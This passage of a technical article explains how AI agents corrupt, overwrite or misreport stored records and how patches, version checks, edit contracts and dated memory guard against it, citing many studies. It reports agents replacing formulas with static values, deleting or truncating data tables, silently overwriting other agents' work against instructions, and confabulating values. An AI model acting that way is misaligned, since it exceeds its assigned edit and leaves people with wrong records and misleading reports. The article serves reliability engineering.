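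Two of the cases could easily occur in a purchase register. An agent called WorkBuddy reportedly replaced an averaging formula with its current result, so the displayed value was right but would no longer update. In another task, it changed a payment deadline correctly but dropped the condition that the invoice had to comply with the rules.

### A year of nightly rewrites

Suppose the agent adds the day's 20 entries to the register by writing the whole file out again every night. Each time, it corrupts each entry with probability 0.001, independently of the others, and nothing ever repairs the damage. An entry from the last day goes through one writing. An entry from the first day goes through 250, and has a 22 per cent chance of being wrong by the end of the year. The expected number of wrong entries is

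$$\sum_{k=1}^{250} 20\,(1-0.999^k) \approx 580.$$

If the agent instead writes each entry once and never touches it again, the expected number is

$$5{,}000 \times 0.001 = 5.$$

The model is equally accurate in both cases, but nightly rewriting makes it write 627,500 entries over the year to record 5,000.

This calculation assumes independent errors for simplicity, but Laban and colleagues found that most of the damage in DELEGATE-52 came from occasional large failures. Independent errors would instead corrupt about five entries every night in a full register. A closer model might give each night's rewrite a 1 per cent chance of corrupting a tenth of the register, and otherwise no errors. Each entry still has an average risk of 0.001 per night, so the expected total is still about 580. But about 8 per cent of laboratories would finish the year without an error, while others would lose hundreds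 of entries in one night.

If errors came in occasional bursts, a ten-night trial would have a 90 per cent chance of showing none, and the laboratory might conclude that the method was safe. But comparing 50 random entries with the previous night's copy would reveal a burst 99.5 per cent of the time. If errors were independent, the same check would find an error on a given night only about 5 per cent of the time.

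The risk would also probably rise as the register grew, and an error can make later edits harder. In DELEGATE-52, some instructions became impossible to follow because an earlier edit had destroyed the content they referred to. The figure of 580 is therefore an illustration of how much the number of rewrites matters, even when the model makes very few errors each time, rather than a forecast.

### Patches instead of rewrites

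With a patch, the model writes only the change and where it belongs, and ordinary software applies it to the stored file. The model never retypes the other entries, so it can't mistype them.

*What Survives Self-Evolution* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a useful comparison, although it studied whether a hidden ownership mark in an agent's code would survive if someone copied the code and had a model repeatedly improve it. The mark was in a table of 61 household objects and the places where the agent should look for them. One version of the table named the places, and another used numbers that stood for them. The researchers measured how often a single edit to the file changed or lost the table.

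| Model | Form of the edit | Table with names | Table with numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6 | Patch | 0.7% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3.6 | Full rewrite | 45.8% | 78.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Patch | 4.3% | 3.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Full rewrite | 100% | 100% |

The two Qwen3.6 rows are the better comparison because both used the same program to request the edits, while the full rewrites for gpt-oss-120b came from a different program. In 153 of those 157 rewritten files, gpt-oss-120b copied a few rows and wrote a comment that the rest was the same as the original. The software saved each reply as the complete new file, so the omitted rows were lost.

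Some of these losses were deliberate. The models had instructions to improve the code, and Qwen3.6 often deleted the table on purpose, calling it hard-coded or static in 60 to 83 per cent of its stated reasons. The newer gpt-6-luna cut the table down to the rows it considered useful. These figures therefore overstate the accidental damage from a full rewrite. But deliberate tidying can also harm a register, since a year-old lot number that looks useless will be needed if the manufacturer recalls the lot.

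Adding a comment above the numbered table with an instruction to keep it reduced Qwen3.6's losses from 52.5 to 11.4 per cent of full rewrites.

If the agent replaces every "€45.80" in the register with "€46.20", it also changes older orders for which the old price was correct. The harness should therefore accept a patch only if it targets exactly one entry, preferably by an identifier rather than by matching text.

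*PatchWrite* (Yang, 2026) edits research manuscripts by letting the model replace one block of up to 40 lines. Before saving the patch, software checks that the document compiles, that its citations are known and that its numbers appear in the experiment's log. If any check fails, the file stays as it was.

In a scripted test, the patches preserved an unrelated sentence about a model with 12 layers in all 192 cases, while rewriting the whole section preserved it in none. Yang's scripted rewrite always changed 12 to 16, so this result was built into the test. The test confirms that the software works, but it doesn't measure how often a real model would make that error.

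Yang also had a real model, qwen3.7-plus, propose the patches. The system accepted 75 per cent of them, and the unrelated sentence survived in 94.4 per cent of the accepted ones. Every rejected patch failed because the model tried to delete a line by replacing it with nothing, which the patch format doesn't allow. After Yang added a line about this to the prompt, the system accepted every patch, but the share of accepted patches that fully fixed the original problem fell from 93.75 to 84.9 per cent.

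Two details of PatchWrite would be unsuitable for a register. If a patch fails, the system rewrites the whole section, which brings back the risk the patch was meant to avoid. It would be safer to leave the entry unchanged and alert a person. The number check also tests only whether a number appears in the log, so it would accept the price of ethanol in the entry for acetone.

### Refusing a write from an old copy

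A patch protects the entries that the agent doesn't mention, but the agent can still overwrite someone else's change to the entry it is editing. To prevent this, the harness gives each entry a version number that goes up with every change. If the agent reads the ethanol entry at version 3, its correction has to state that it applies to version 3. If a staff member has since edited the entry, it is at version 4, so the harness rejects the correction and shows the agent the current text.

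Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, use a stricter rule in STORM, a system for several agents that edit the same code. It covers every file the agent has read, as well as the one it wants to change. If $S$ is the set of files $g$ that the agent has read, the system accepts a write only if

$$v_g^{\text{read}} = v_g^{\text{now}} \quad \text{for every } g \in S,$$

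where $v_g^{\text{read}}$ is the file's version when the agent last read it and $v_g^{\text{now}}$ is its version at the time of writing. After a rejection, the agent gets the new content, a list of what has changed and a short reservation on the file, so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's work.

The researchers tested this on 16 programming projects with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On average, STORM's code passed 82.5 per cent of each project's tests. The score was 63.8 per cent when each agent worked on a separate copy and the system merged the copies afterwards, and 65.4 per cent when the agents shared the files and were told to keep to their own. Liu and colleagues report that agents frequently broke those instructions and silently overwrote each other's work. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, however, a single agent did slightly better than STORM. The scores measure whether the software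 works, so they are only indirect evidence about lost entries.

Another approach is to lock the register while one agent uses it. This is safe but slow, because the lock lasts as long as the agent is thinking. Lyu and colleagues compared several methods on ten workloads designed to cause conflicts. Without any coordination, agents reached a correct result in only 13 per cent of trials. Locking was 1.04 times as fast as running the agents one after another, and agents often waited for each other's locks. Having an agent start again after every conflict was slower than running the agents one after another and used 1.83 times as many tokens.

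Their own system notifies an agent when something it read has changed, and the agent decides which of its actions to repeat. This was 1.4 times as fast as taking turns, with correctness within 5 per cent. The overhead of safety depends heavily on how often agents interfere with each other. Khan found that one method of rejecting outdated writes added only about 8 per cent to token use on one workload, while locking multiplied it by as much as 2.3.

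A laboratory with 20 new entries a day doesn't need several agents writing at once, so it can let them take turns. It still needs version numbers, because staff may correct an entry by hand while the agent is working. Each entry should have its own version number. If the whole register shared one, recording any new delivery would invalidate the agent's correction to the ethanol price.

### Why a clean merge can still be wrong

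Programmers often handle simultaneous edits with Git, a system that keeps every saved version of a set of files. In a three-way merge, Git compares two edited copies with the version they both started from. If the edits affect separate parts of the text, Git combines them automatically, without checking that the result is correct. If they overlap, it reports a conflict.

For example, the laboratory's order lists 12 bottles of acetone for €582.00 and 21 bottles of ethanol for €961.80. A member of staff reduces the ethanol to 20 bottles and its line total to €916.00. Meanwhile, the agent works from the earlier version and adds an order total of €1,543.80 at the end of a long file. Each edit is correct for the version it was made in, and Git can combine them without a conflict, but the correct total is now €1,498.00.

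Lyu and colleagues recorded a similar failure on a live computer cluster. One agent was repairing services that ran a faulty software image. Before it finished, another agent copied the image setting from one of those services to prepare a test release. The agents changed different objects and both reported success, but the test release ended up with the faulty image. STORM's rule, which rejects a write based on something that has since changed, is designed for this kind of error.

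A merge can also accept an edit that the agent had no permission to make, because Git doesn't check edits against the user's request. If the agent corrects the ethanol price and also rounds an acetone price that nobody else has changed, Git accepts the rounded price without reporting a conflict.

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RevGuard*, tackle this problem by writing down the limits of an edit before the agent makes it. Their system works on documents in LaTeX, a typesetting language. From the user's instruction, a model drafts a contract

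$$C = (v, R, W, A, B, P),$$

where $v$ is the version the agent read, $R$ and $W$ are what it may read and write, $A$ is the set of files it may change, $B$ is the maximum number of changed lines, and $P$ is a list of exact passages that must survive. In one version of the system, a second model reviews the draft. Ordinary software then enforces the contract, and saves only the exact edit that passed its checks. If the document has changed since then, the software refuses to save. The agent can't loosen the contract once it has started editing.

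For the ethanol correction, the contract could name the current version of the register, allow a change to one line, and list the order's lot number and quantity as text that must remain.

The researchers compared several methods on 30 tasks with GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They introduced controlled faults, such as an unrelated change to another file, and counted how many reached the saved document.

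| Method | Tasks completed | Faults saved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replace the whole file | 8 of 179 | 0 |
| Patch without further checks | 46 of 180 | 132 |
| Patch tied to the file's content | 57 of 180 | 120 |
| Git three-way merge | 53 of 180 | 123 |
| Contract from one model | 161 of 180 | 0 |
| Contract reviewed by a second model | 151 of 180 | 0 |

In the Git test, the agent reached the merge in 176 of the 180 cases, and all 176 merges were clean. Git did what it is designed to do when the document had changed in the meantime or a colleague had edited another part of the same file, completing all 36 of these tasks and saving no faults. All 123 faults came from the other 144 cases, where the problem was an unauthorised change or the loss of something protected. The patch results are just as important for a register, because a patch limits what the model retypes but doesn't by itself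 check whether the edit should be made.

The researchers introduced the faults themselves, so the figure of 123 doesn't estimate how often agents make such errors. They added the Git comparison later, at a reviewer's request, and couldn't resolve their strongest planned claim because one setup failed. The tests covered small models and short edits to LaTeX files. Within those limits, the difference between 0 faults and more than 100 is hard to dismiss.

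A contract can also be too strict. In a separate test, contracts written by the task designers led to slightly fewer completed edits (44 of 48) than contracts drafted by a model (46 of 48). An edit can meet the terms of its contract and still be wrong. In one case, the agent had to change a heading but changed the same words in a comment higher up in the file. The edit stayed within its two-line limit, and the system saved it. Similarly, a contract for the ethanol entry would allow the agent to type €42.60 instead of €46.20, so the harness still has to compare the new price with the supplier's letter.

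### Files in which the agent may only mark entries

In some files, the agent needs to change only one field. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes such a file for agents that build software over many sessions. The file lists every feature the finished program should have, with test steps and a field for whether the feature passes. According to JR Academy, a training provider that summarises the advice, agents may only change that field to true and may not remove or edit anything else. ZenML, a software company, quotes this instruction from the prompt: "It is unacceptable to remove or edit tests".

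Anthropic also recommends storing records in JSON, a format with named fields. Its models were less likely to inappropriately change or overwrite JSON files than files in Markdown, a simple format for ordinary text. The summaries include no figures for this difference. An agent can still save a damaged JSON file, and STORM's comparison suggests that instructions alone are weak protection when several agents work on the same files.

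Software can enforce the rule because the permitted change is narrow. Before saving the file, the harness compares the old and new versions and rejects the new one if anything other than a "passes" field has changed. The laboratory could use the same check for a list of expected deliveries, where the agent may mark an order as received but can't alter the supplier, item or quantity. The check wouldn't stop the agent from marking the wrong order.

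## Recording values that change

Those safeguards protect the values that an edit should leave alone, but some values have to change. A supplier raises a price, the laboratory drops a supplier, or a correction arrives weeks late. In supersession, a later value replaces an earlier one, which the store keeps as history. If ethanol used to cost €45.80 a bottle and now costs €46.20, then €46.20 is the current value and €45.80 is a superseded value, which is no longer true but still explains the old invoices. An agent can't tell from the current price alone how often the price has changed or what it was before the last rise. Software can compute this kind of derived state from the history.

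### Why a search returns both prices

A similarity search compares a question with each stored entry. The entries "Ethanol costs €45.80" and "Ethanol costs €46.20" are almost identical, and the question "What does ethanol cost now?" contains neither price. Both entries therefore match the question about equally well, and incidental differences in wording determine which ranks first. Ding and colleagues warn that an old summary can override fresh evidence because it ranks higher in a search.

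*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested similarity search on 468 real facts that had changed, such as which team a cyclist rode for. The store received every version of each fact in date order, and each question asked for the current one. The search ranked an outdated version first 53 per cent of the time.

Sorting the two best matches by date put the current version first 92.5 per cent of the time. But the answering model read five entries without dates, and the outdated version was usually still among them. Sorting lowered Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 55.8 to 32.9 per cent and raised GLM-4.6's only from 61.1 to 67.7 per cent. When Murshed added the year to each entry, both models answered about 95 per cent of the questions correctly.

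Murshed also compared two methods that returned the same first entry for all 468 questions. One left the outdated versions further down the list, and the other had removed them from the store. When the entries were undated, Qwen2.5-14B answered 32.7 per cent of the questions correctly with the first method and 98.3 per cent with the second. When they were dated, it scored 98.3 per cent with both. Newer models may handle undated entries better, but the harness can easily include each entry's date in the text given to the model.

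### One price under five policies

Suppose the agent reads a price list on 10 January and records that ethanol costs €45.80 from 1 January. On 1 March, the laboratory orders 21 bottles at that price. On 20 March, a letter arrives from the supplier saying the price has been €46.20 since 15 February. On 1 April, a buyer asks what the price is now, and an auditor asks what the laboratory believed it was on 1 March. The agent's answers depend on what it did with the letter.

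| Policy | What the store holds after 20 March | Price now | Price believed on 1 March |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overwrite in place | €46.20 | €46.20 | no answer |
| Append everything | both prices, each with its date of entry | €46.20, if something picks the newer entry | €45.80 |
| Last write wins | €46.20 | €46.20 | no answer |
| Explicit retirement | €46.20, and €45.80 marked as superseded | €46.20 | €45.80, if the mark has a date |
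| Two time stamps | both prices, each with two periods | €46.20 | €45.80 |

If the agent overwrites the old price, it can no longer answer the auditor's question, and it may give the new price instead of reporting that the old one is missing. *LEDGER* (Islam, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with Mem0, which overwrites memories when it updates them. Using GPT-4.1-mini, Mem0 correctly answered 27 of 93 questions about earlier dates, compared with 74 when the model read the whole history. Another 27 of Mem0's answers gave a later value for an earlier date. Mem0 also extracts and searches for information differently, so overwriting may not explain the whole gap.

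Under last write wins, software keeps one value for each key (an identifier for the fact, such as the supplier's article number), and each new value replaces the previous one. The model no longer chooses which entry to use, but "last" has to be defined. If a misfiled copy of the January price list turns up on 25 March, a rule based on arrival restores the old price of €45.80, while a rule based on the date each price takes effect keeps the current €46.20.

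With explicit retirement, the agent marks the old entry as superseded, and ordinary searches skip it. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) describes a system that gives each fact a start date, an end date and a link to its replacement. An earlier version also merged near-duplicates as it stored them. It did worse than a plain search on facts that hadn't changed, because merging discarded details needed to answer later questions. The later version retires a fact only when a new one contradicts it.

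### When it was true and when the system recorded it

The fifth policy stores two periods with every fact. Valid time is the period in which the fact was true, and transaction time is the period in which the system held it as its current record. Databases with both are called bitemporal. *TGMS*, a graph database for agents, handles a backdated correction by closing the old version's transaction time and writing new versions, as Zhang (2026), in *TGMS*, explains. For the ethanol, this gives three versions:

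| Version | Price | Valid time | Transaction time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | €45.80 | from 1 January | 10 January to 20 March |
| B | €45.80 | 1 January to 15 February | from 20 March |
| C | €46.20 | from 15 February | from 20 March |

Each query needs two dates, the date $t$ that the question is about and the date $s$ of the register to consult. The software returns the version for which

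$$v_{\text{start}} \le t < v_{\text{end}} \quad \text{and} \quad r_{\text{start}} \le s < r_{\text{end}},$$

where $v$ marks the limits of valid time and $r$ those of transaction time. For the buyer, both dates are 1 April, which gives version C. For the auditor, both are 1 March, which gives version A.

With both dates, the laboratory can also find what the ethanol really cost on 1 March. Setting $t$ to 1 March and $s$ to 1 April gives version C, €46.20. The laboratory therefore owes another €8.40 for its 21 bottles, and version A explains why it approved the lower price. *post-graph-rag* (2026) describes using transaction time as reconstructing a past answer rather than a past world. A company needs that past answer when it has to explain a decision.

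One time stamp is enough if changes are always reported in the order they happened. *Presentation, Not Mechanism* (2026) takes this condition from database theory. A backdated letter does not meet it. LEDGER, for example, gives every change the date of the message that reports it. It would answer both the buyer and the auditor correctly, but it would wrongly give €45.80 as the true price on 1 March.

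Zhang also distinguishes a change in the world from an error in the record. If the laboratory drops a supplier on 30 June, the agent ends the contract's valid time on that date, and it remains true that the contract existed in May. If the contract turns out never to have covered ethanol, the entry was wrong from the start, and the agent has to correct it. An agent that only ends that entry's valid time will keep reporting that the contract used to cover ethanol.

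On 13 questions about corrected records, each run three times with Qwen2.5-14B, TGMS scored 89.7 per cent. Two systems that stored only the latest state scored zero, and a text search scored 15.4 per cent. This shows the value of keeping the earlier state, which none of the other systems had. On the full set of 94 tasks, TGMS scored only 40.8 per cent, though the next best system scored 15.2 per cent.

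### Zep's temporal graph

*Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent memory that stores facts as links between entities in a graph. Each link has four dates: when the fact became true, when it stopped being true, when the system created the link and when the system invalidated it. Zep uses the time of a message to turn phrases such as "two weeks ago" into dates.

When a new fact arrives, a language model compares it with related links. If the new fact contradicts an old one over the same period, Zep keeps the old link but ends its validity on the date the new fact takes effect. In the example, the €45.80 link would stop being valid on 15 February. Zep gives priority to newly arrived information, which is right for the supplier's letter but risky for an old price list that turns up late.

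A system can store these dates and still not use them. Murshed tested Graphiti, the engine inside Zep, on 150 facts with Qwen2.5-14B. Graphiti marked the old link as invalid in 157 of 179 cases, but its default search did not take this into account. The first result was current for 34.7 per cent of the questions, which rose to 83.3 per cent when Murshed put the valid links first. Anyone who installs such a system can check for this problem by changing a test price and looking at what the search returns.

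### What TEPA's append-only result means

Old entries can be worse than no memory. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) simulated an agent that had to choose the right tool for each task and could reuse what had worked before. Each of the 50 runs had 160 tasks in four phases. In the third phase, a full reversal, the tool that used to work stopped working, and the agent wasn't told.

| Method | Success during the full reversal |
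| --- | --- |
| No memory | 30.9% |
| Append-only | 21.0% |
| Last write wins | 21.0% |
| Forget everything after detected failures | 79.6% |
| TEPA | 95.0% |

TEPA stores each experience under a key and counts later results that support or contradict it. It retires a memory to an archive when, for example, there have been at least three recent attempts under that key and fewer than 34 per cent have succeeded. Most of TEPA's remaining errors came just after the reversal, before it had enough contrary evidence.

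In this study, "append-only" means that every stored item stays active and no step works out the current value from the stored items, so a search can return an outdated item as if it were current. Software can instead read the whole log and show the model only the latest valid entry. APEX-MEM, for instance, combines append-only storage with a step that resolves changes when someone asks a question, according to *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026). TEPA itself keeps its retired memories. The result is a reason to avoid showing a model old entries as current ones, but not to avoid storing them in a log.

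The score for last write wins also depends on the set-up. The method stored only successful attempts, so after the reversal it kept the old memory until the agent happened to succeed in a new way. A supplier's letter, by contrast, gives the new price directly. Zhou and colleagues ran a test closer to the supplier case on part of MemoryAgentBench, where each new fact appears explicitly in the text and DeepSeek-v4-Flash answers the questions. Last write wins and TEPA both scored 89.0 per cent, compared with 58.3 per cent for append-only.

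The tool simulations used fixed programs instead of a language model, so they don't measure how often a real model follows an outdated memory. Retirement didn't help in every test. On a much longer version of the MemoryAgentBench task, with at most 100 questions, append-only scored 35 per cent and TEPA scored zero. Zhou and colleagues attribute TEPA's failure to difficulty selecting the right text from a long context.

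### Changes that nobody announces

The supplier's letter says outright that the price has changed, but news of a change is often less direct. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 cases in which a new statement makes an old one outdated without contradicting it. In one, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for an apartment in Portland. In a harder one, a user who cycles to work breaks a leg, which changes the commute even though the new statement doesn't mention cycling. Similarly, a supplier might announce that its solvent plant is closing without listing the deliveries this affects.

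The researchers hid each pair of statements in a history of up to 150,000 tokens and tested the model in three ways. They asked directly whether the old statement still held, made a request that assumed it did ("since the user rides a bike every day, ..."), and made a neutral request that depended on the new situation.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 55.2 per cent overall, and GPT-5.4 scored 15.7 per cent. When a new statement concerned the same attribute as the old one, as with the move to Portland, Gemini recognised the change 92 per cent of the time if asked directly, but it rejected the outdated assumption in only 30 per cent of the requests that contained one. Newer models have since replaced both, but the weakness matters for a register because people often put old values into their requests. If someone writes "Order 20 more bottles at €45.80" and that price is out of date, the harness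 can catch the error by comparing it with the current entry before sending the order.

Two time stamps don't help if the system fails to detect the change. Zep, using GPT-4o-mini, scored 6.0 per cent on STALE. LightMem, a memory system using the same model, retrieved the new evidence for 77.5 per cent of the direct questions but still answered 56.1 per cent of those incorrectly. Much of the problem arose when LightMem stored the new information. It found the old memory in 60.5 per cent of cases, but classified only 3.3 per cent of those old memories as needing an update.

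CUPMem, the researchers' own prototype, makes this decision explicitly. For each new session, a model looks for older memories that it might affect, including ones about related matters, and marks each as current, outdated, replaced or unresolved. This raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7 to 68.0 per cent, though CUPMem passed fewer than half of the neutral requests. The "unresolved" status would be useful in a register, for example when a supplier announces a price rise without giving the amount. The old price is then no longer safe to use, and the new one is not yet known.

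### Penalising answers that use old values

A test can miss outdated information if it checks only that the right facts appear in an answer. In *From Recall to Forgetting*, Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026) designed the Memora benchmark to also check that outdated facts are absent. They simulated conversations between an assistant and ten invented professionals over a week, a month and a quarter. The quarter-long simulations averaged 1,991 sessions and 1,171 changes to the stored information per person. Of these changes, 18 per cent were updates and 19 per cent were deletions. The benchmark's 600 questions tested whether the assistant could remember facts, reason from several facts and make recommendations.

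Each question has a list of facts that the answer must include and a list of outdated facts that it must not. The benchmark's measure, Forgetting-Aware Memory Accuracy (FAMA), combines them:

$$\text{FAMA} = \max\bigl(0,\; P - \lambda(1 - A)\bigr), \qquad \lambda = \frac{N_{\text{forget}}}{N_{\text{presence}} + N_{\text{forget}}}$$

Here $P$ is the share of required facts in the answer, $A$ is the share of outdated facts that the answer correctly omits, and the two $N$s count the outdated and required facts. Suppose an answer about ethanol must include the current price, its start date and the supplier, and must omit the old price. An answer that includes the old price along with the three required facts has $P = 1$, $A = 0$ and $\lambda = 1/4$, so it scores 0.75. That score is too high if the answer presents both prices as current, but too low if it marks the old price as past, as in "€46.20,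 up from €45.80". A laboratory would do better to check each price together with its date.

With GPT-4o-mini writing the answers, the six memory systems scored between 40 and 72 out of 100 on remembering after a week, and between 15 and 41 after a quarter. Their average penalty for outdated information grew from 18.2 to 29.5 points, on a scale of 300 for the three kinds of task combined. The penalty shrank for language models that read the conversations directly, but only because the longer histories no longer fitted in their context windows, so they lost both old and new facts.

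The main cause of errors depended on the task. Uddin and colleagues examined 75 wrong answers, 25 from the best memory system for each of three kinds of task. Outdated information caused 16 of the 25 bad recommendations. Finding only some of the relevant memories caused 18 of the 25 errors in remembering and all 25 errors in reasoning.

### What code can decide

Once the facts are in a structured form, ordinary code can handle much of supersession by comparing keys, putting dates in order, closing one period and opening the next. In LEDGER, a model proposes each fact as a key and a value, and fixed rules determine how the software records it. If the value matches the current one, the software adds the new source as further support. If the value differs and the source is at least as trusted, the software closes the old entry and opens a new one. If the value differs but the source is less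 trusted, the software files the value as disputed and doesn't show it to the answering model.

On held-out test data, LEDGER answered 88.2 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 83.3 per cent when the model read the full history. On the development data, it failed 47 of 512 questions, none because of a wrongly applied rule. In 20 of these, the model couldn't match the question to a stored fact. Another 16 concerned a time before the first value the model had extracted, and four involved updates it had missed. The researchers wrote both the rules and the test, so these results don't show that their ranking of sources is right. LEDGER ranks a user's statement above a document, but a laboratory would probably want the opposite for a supplier's prices.

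Date order also isn't enough to identify an update. If the supplier writes in May that "ethanol used to cost €45.80", that is the latest price mentioned but not the current one. *DuplexLedger* (2026) therefore lets a new value replace an old one only if it has the same key, comes later, counts as an update and passes a threshold for writing. Software can check the key and the order, but deciding whether the sentence reports an update requires interpreting it.

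The hardest judgement is often whether two statements concern the same thing. In Murshed's tests, a program that matched exact names put the current fact first 97.2 per cent of the time when every statement used the full name, but only 16.9 per cent of the time when later statements used short forms, such as a surname alone. Matching similar spellings reached 71.4 per cent, or 83.1 per cent when the program also applied it to the questions. Adding a list of known short forms raised the rate to 91.2 per cent. TEPA also depends on good keys. When Zhou and colleagues corrupted 20 per cent of the keys, its success during the reversal fell from 95.0 to 77.7 per cent.

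A wrong match can also destroy a good entry. Murshed tested ERASE, a method in which a model reviews the five stored facts closest to each new statement and keeps, rewrites or deletes them. Qwen2.5-14B deleted facts about people and organisations that the new statement didn't mention, and the search no longer returned any version of 13.3 per cent of the facts. With GLM-4.6, ERASE put the current fact first 95.3 per cent of the time, so a better model helps. But with either model, retiring an entry is safer than deleting it, because someone can restore an entry that was retired by mistake.

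The laboratory can avoid most of this by using the supplier, article number and bottle size as the key, which code can match exactly. Some letters still need interpretation, such as one that refers only to "our ethanol", or one that offers €44.00 a bottle for orders of 50 or more, which adds a second price without replacing the first. In such cases, the harness can store the letter, keep the current price and ask a person whether the new figure replaces it.

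## Retrieving an entry and reporting it correctly

The agent can still report a wrong value even if every value in the register is correct and current. In HaluMem, Chen and colleagues found that answer quality depended heavily on what the systems had stored. But an agent also has to find the entry, use it and write its value down correctly.

Suppose the manufacturer recalls lot 00417 in November. According to the register, the laboratory bought 1,500 grams of it in February, and 500 grams of lot 00471 in May. Someone asks the agent how much of the recalled lot the laboratory bought.

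| What goes wrong | Possible answer |
| --- | --- |
| The search doesn't return the entry | There is no record of that lot |
| The search returns the entry for lot 00471 instead | 500 grams |
| The search returns the right entry, but the model relies on an old summary | About a kilogram |
| The model changes the value while retyping it | 1,050 grams |

The agent can also answer when the register has no matching entry. If the recall were for lot 00418, which the laboratory never bought, the model might still give a plausible quantity. Apart from the false "no record", all of these answers are hallucinated recall, because the agent confidently reports something that the register contradicts or doesn't contain. The person who asked can't tell them apart, but each has a different cause and needs a different repair.

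### Exact, keyword and similarity search

In an exact lookup, software compares the key in the query with the keys in the register, character by character, and returns the entries that match. If none match, it returns nothing. A lookup for "417" therefore fails when the register has "00417", unless the harness first converts lot numbers to a standard form. Two suppliers may also use the same lot number, so the key should include the supplier.

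A keyword search ranks entries by the words they share with the query and gives more weight to rare words. This works well for lot numbers, which appear in very few entries, as long as the software treats each number as a single word. The search doesn't match synonyms, so a query for "propanone" misses an entry that uses "acetone", another name for the same substance.

A vector similarity search can find synonyms, because it ranks the entries by how closely their vectors (the lists of numbers that encode each text) point in the same direction as the query's. The usual score for a query $q$ and an entry $e$ is

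$$\text{sim}(q, e) = \frac{q \cdot e}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert e \rVert}.$$

A simple kind of vector shows why this is the wrong tool for identifiers. It counts each pair of neighbouring characters in the text, including spaces. The query "lot 00417" has 8 different pairs. The entry "lot 00471 acetone" has 16 pairs and shares 6 of them with the query, so its score is $6/\sqrt{8 \times 16} \approx 0.53$. The entry "lot 00417 acetone" shares all 8 and scores 0.71, which puts the right lot first. But if that entry also includes a storage instruction and has 48 different pairs, its score falls to $8/\sqrt{8 \times 48} \approx 0.41$, and the wrong lot ranks first because its entry is shorter.

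Trained embedding models are much more sophisticated and would give different scores, but they also compress each entry into one vector that mainly represents its meaning. Swapping two digits in a lot number barely changes that meaning.

| What the question mentions | Exact lookup | Keyword search | Similarity search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 00417, which is in the register | The entry for 00417 | The entry for 00417 | The entries for 00417 and 00471, in either order |
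| 00418, which isn't | Nothing | Nothing | The entries for similar lots |
| Something to degrease glassware | Can't run without a key | Entries that contain these words | Probably acetone and other solvents |

Similarity search also misses entries when many are about the same topic. *MemTrace* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a store that contained the fact that a man called Calvin had recently got a Ferrari, but the search returned vaguer entries about vehicles and motivation instead. When the answer to a question was a list of activities, the search often failed to return all the separate entries needed. This would matter in a product recall that covers several lots, because a search that returns only the ten best matches doesn't show whether there are other relevant entries.

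A search can also return an entry that lacks the decisive detail. In an example from Garg and colleagues, Amara writes postcards to a former teacher only when she is in her hometown. The store included this condition, but the search returned an entry that mentioned only "certain visits to places". When asked whether Amara would write from a distant resort, the model answered "maybe" instead of "no".

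Better searching would fix many wrong answers, but not all. In another paper called *MemTrace* (2026), accuracy on 80 questions rose from 16.9 to 82.5 per cent when the model received the right evidence directly.

### Entries that the model reads but doesn't use

In *Conversational Hallucination Drift*, Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya sort memory failures into commission, omission, distortion and confabulation. In an omission, the search fails and the model reports that it couldn't find the answer. In a confabulation, the model gives a wrong answer even though the right one is already in its context. Other writers often use "confabulation" for any invented answer. Commission usually means asserting something false, and distortion usually means altering something true.

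A memory system built on Qwen3-32B answered only 24.9 per cent of the 500 questions in LongMemEval correctly, about as well as a commercial system based on the much older GPT-3.5. Three people labelled the results, with a high level of agreement. The score is too low to represent current agents, but the results show that omission and confabulation need different repairs. A better search can turn an omission into a correct answer, but it can't prevent a confabulation, which happens after the search has succeeded.

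An agent may also fail to act on a value it has retrieved. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, simulated users who mention a fact in one session, such as an agreed refund, and change it in a later one. The agent then gets a task that requires the latest value. With similarity search, GPT-4.1-mini received the latest value in 55 of these tasks but acted on it in only 30. The 30 may be a slight undercount, because the checking program sometimes missed values that the agent had written in another format.

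Similarity search failed on some tasks with changed facts partly because it returned old and new values together, with nothing to show which was newer. The agent sometimes averaged them, asked the user or picked the old one. A store that overwrites old facts avoided most of these errors. With GPT-4.1-mini, the agent completed 75 to 100 per cent of these tasks using the fact store, depending on the type of work, and 35 to 70 per cent using similarity search. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5, tested only on customer support, it completed all of them using the fact store and 75 per cent using similarity search.

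An agent can have good reason not to act on a value it retrieves. When Claude Opus 4.8 read the full history of the customer-support sessions, it completed only 75 per cent of the tasks. It quoted the right refund but declined to pay it, because the only evidence for the change was its own earlier messages repeating what the user had claimed. Mishra and Mishra consider this arguably correct for an agent that handles real money. These refusals are also a reason to attach a source to every entry, since a link to the supplier's letter is better evidence than the agent's own messages.

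*Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) studied what happens to stored memories after an agent receives them. The agent, based on gpt-6-luna, attempted the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified four times with each of four memory configurations, or 8,000 runs in total. Another model then judged from the logs whether each delivered entry was relevant, whether the agent acted on it, and whether that helped.

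Between 71.5 and 98.6 per cent of the entries in an average delivery were irrelevant, depending on the configuration. The agent left 51 to 80 per cent of the relevant ones unused, and many of these contained information it didn't already have. It acted on 714 entries, of which 421 helped, 16 did harm, 64 made no difference and 213 had an unclear effect.

Of the entries that the agent acted on, it first used 51.8 per cent some time after the step in which it received them. A test of only the next step would therefore miss about half of the uses. The agent repaired about 73 per cent of the bugs with all four configurations, the same as with no memory.

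Most of these memories were advice, and the agent could usually repair the bug without them, so the 51 to 80 per cent figure doesn't estimate how often an agent would ignore a price that someone has asked for. The harm from irrelevant entries matters more for a register. In one run, a stored procedure for a different bug led the agent to work on the wrong part of a program for several steps, until a test showed that the fault was elsewhere. An entry for the wrong lot could mislead an agent in the same way, but no test would reveal the error.

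### What happens when a model retypes a value

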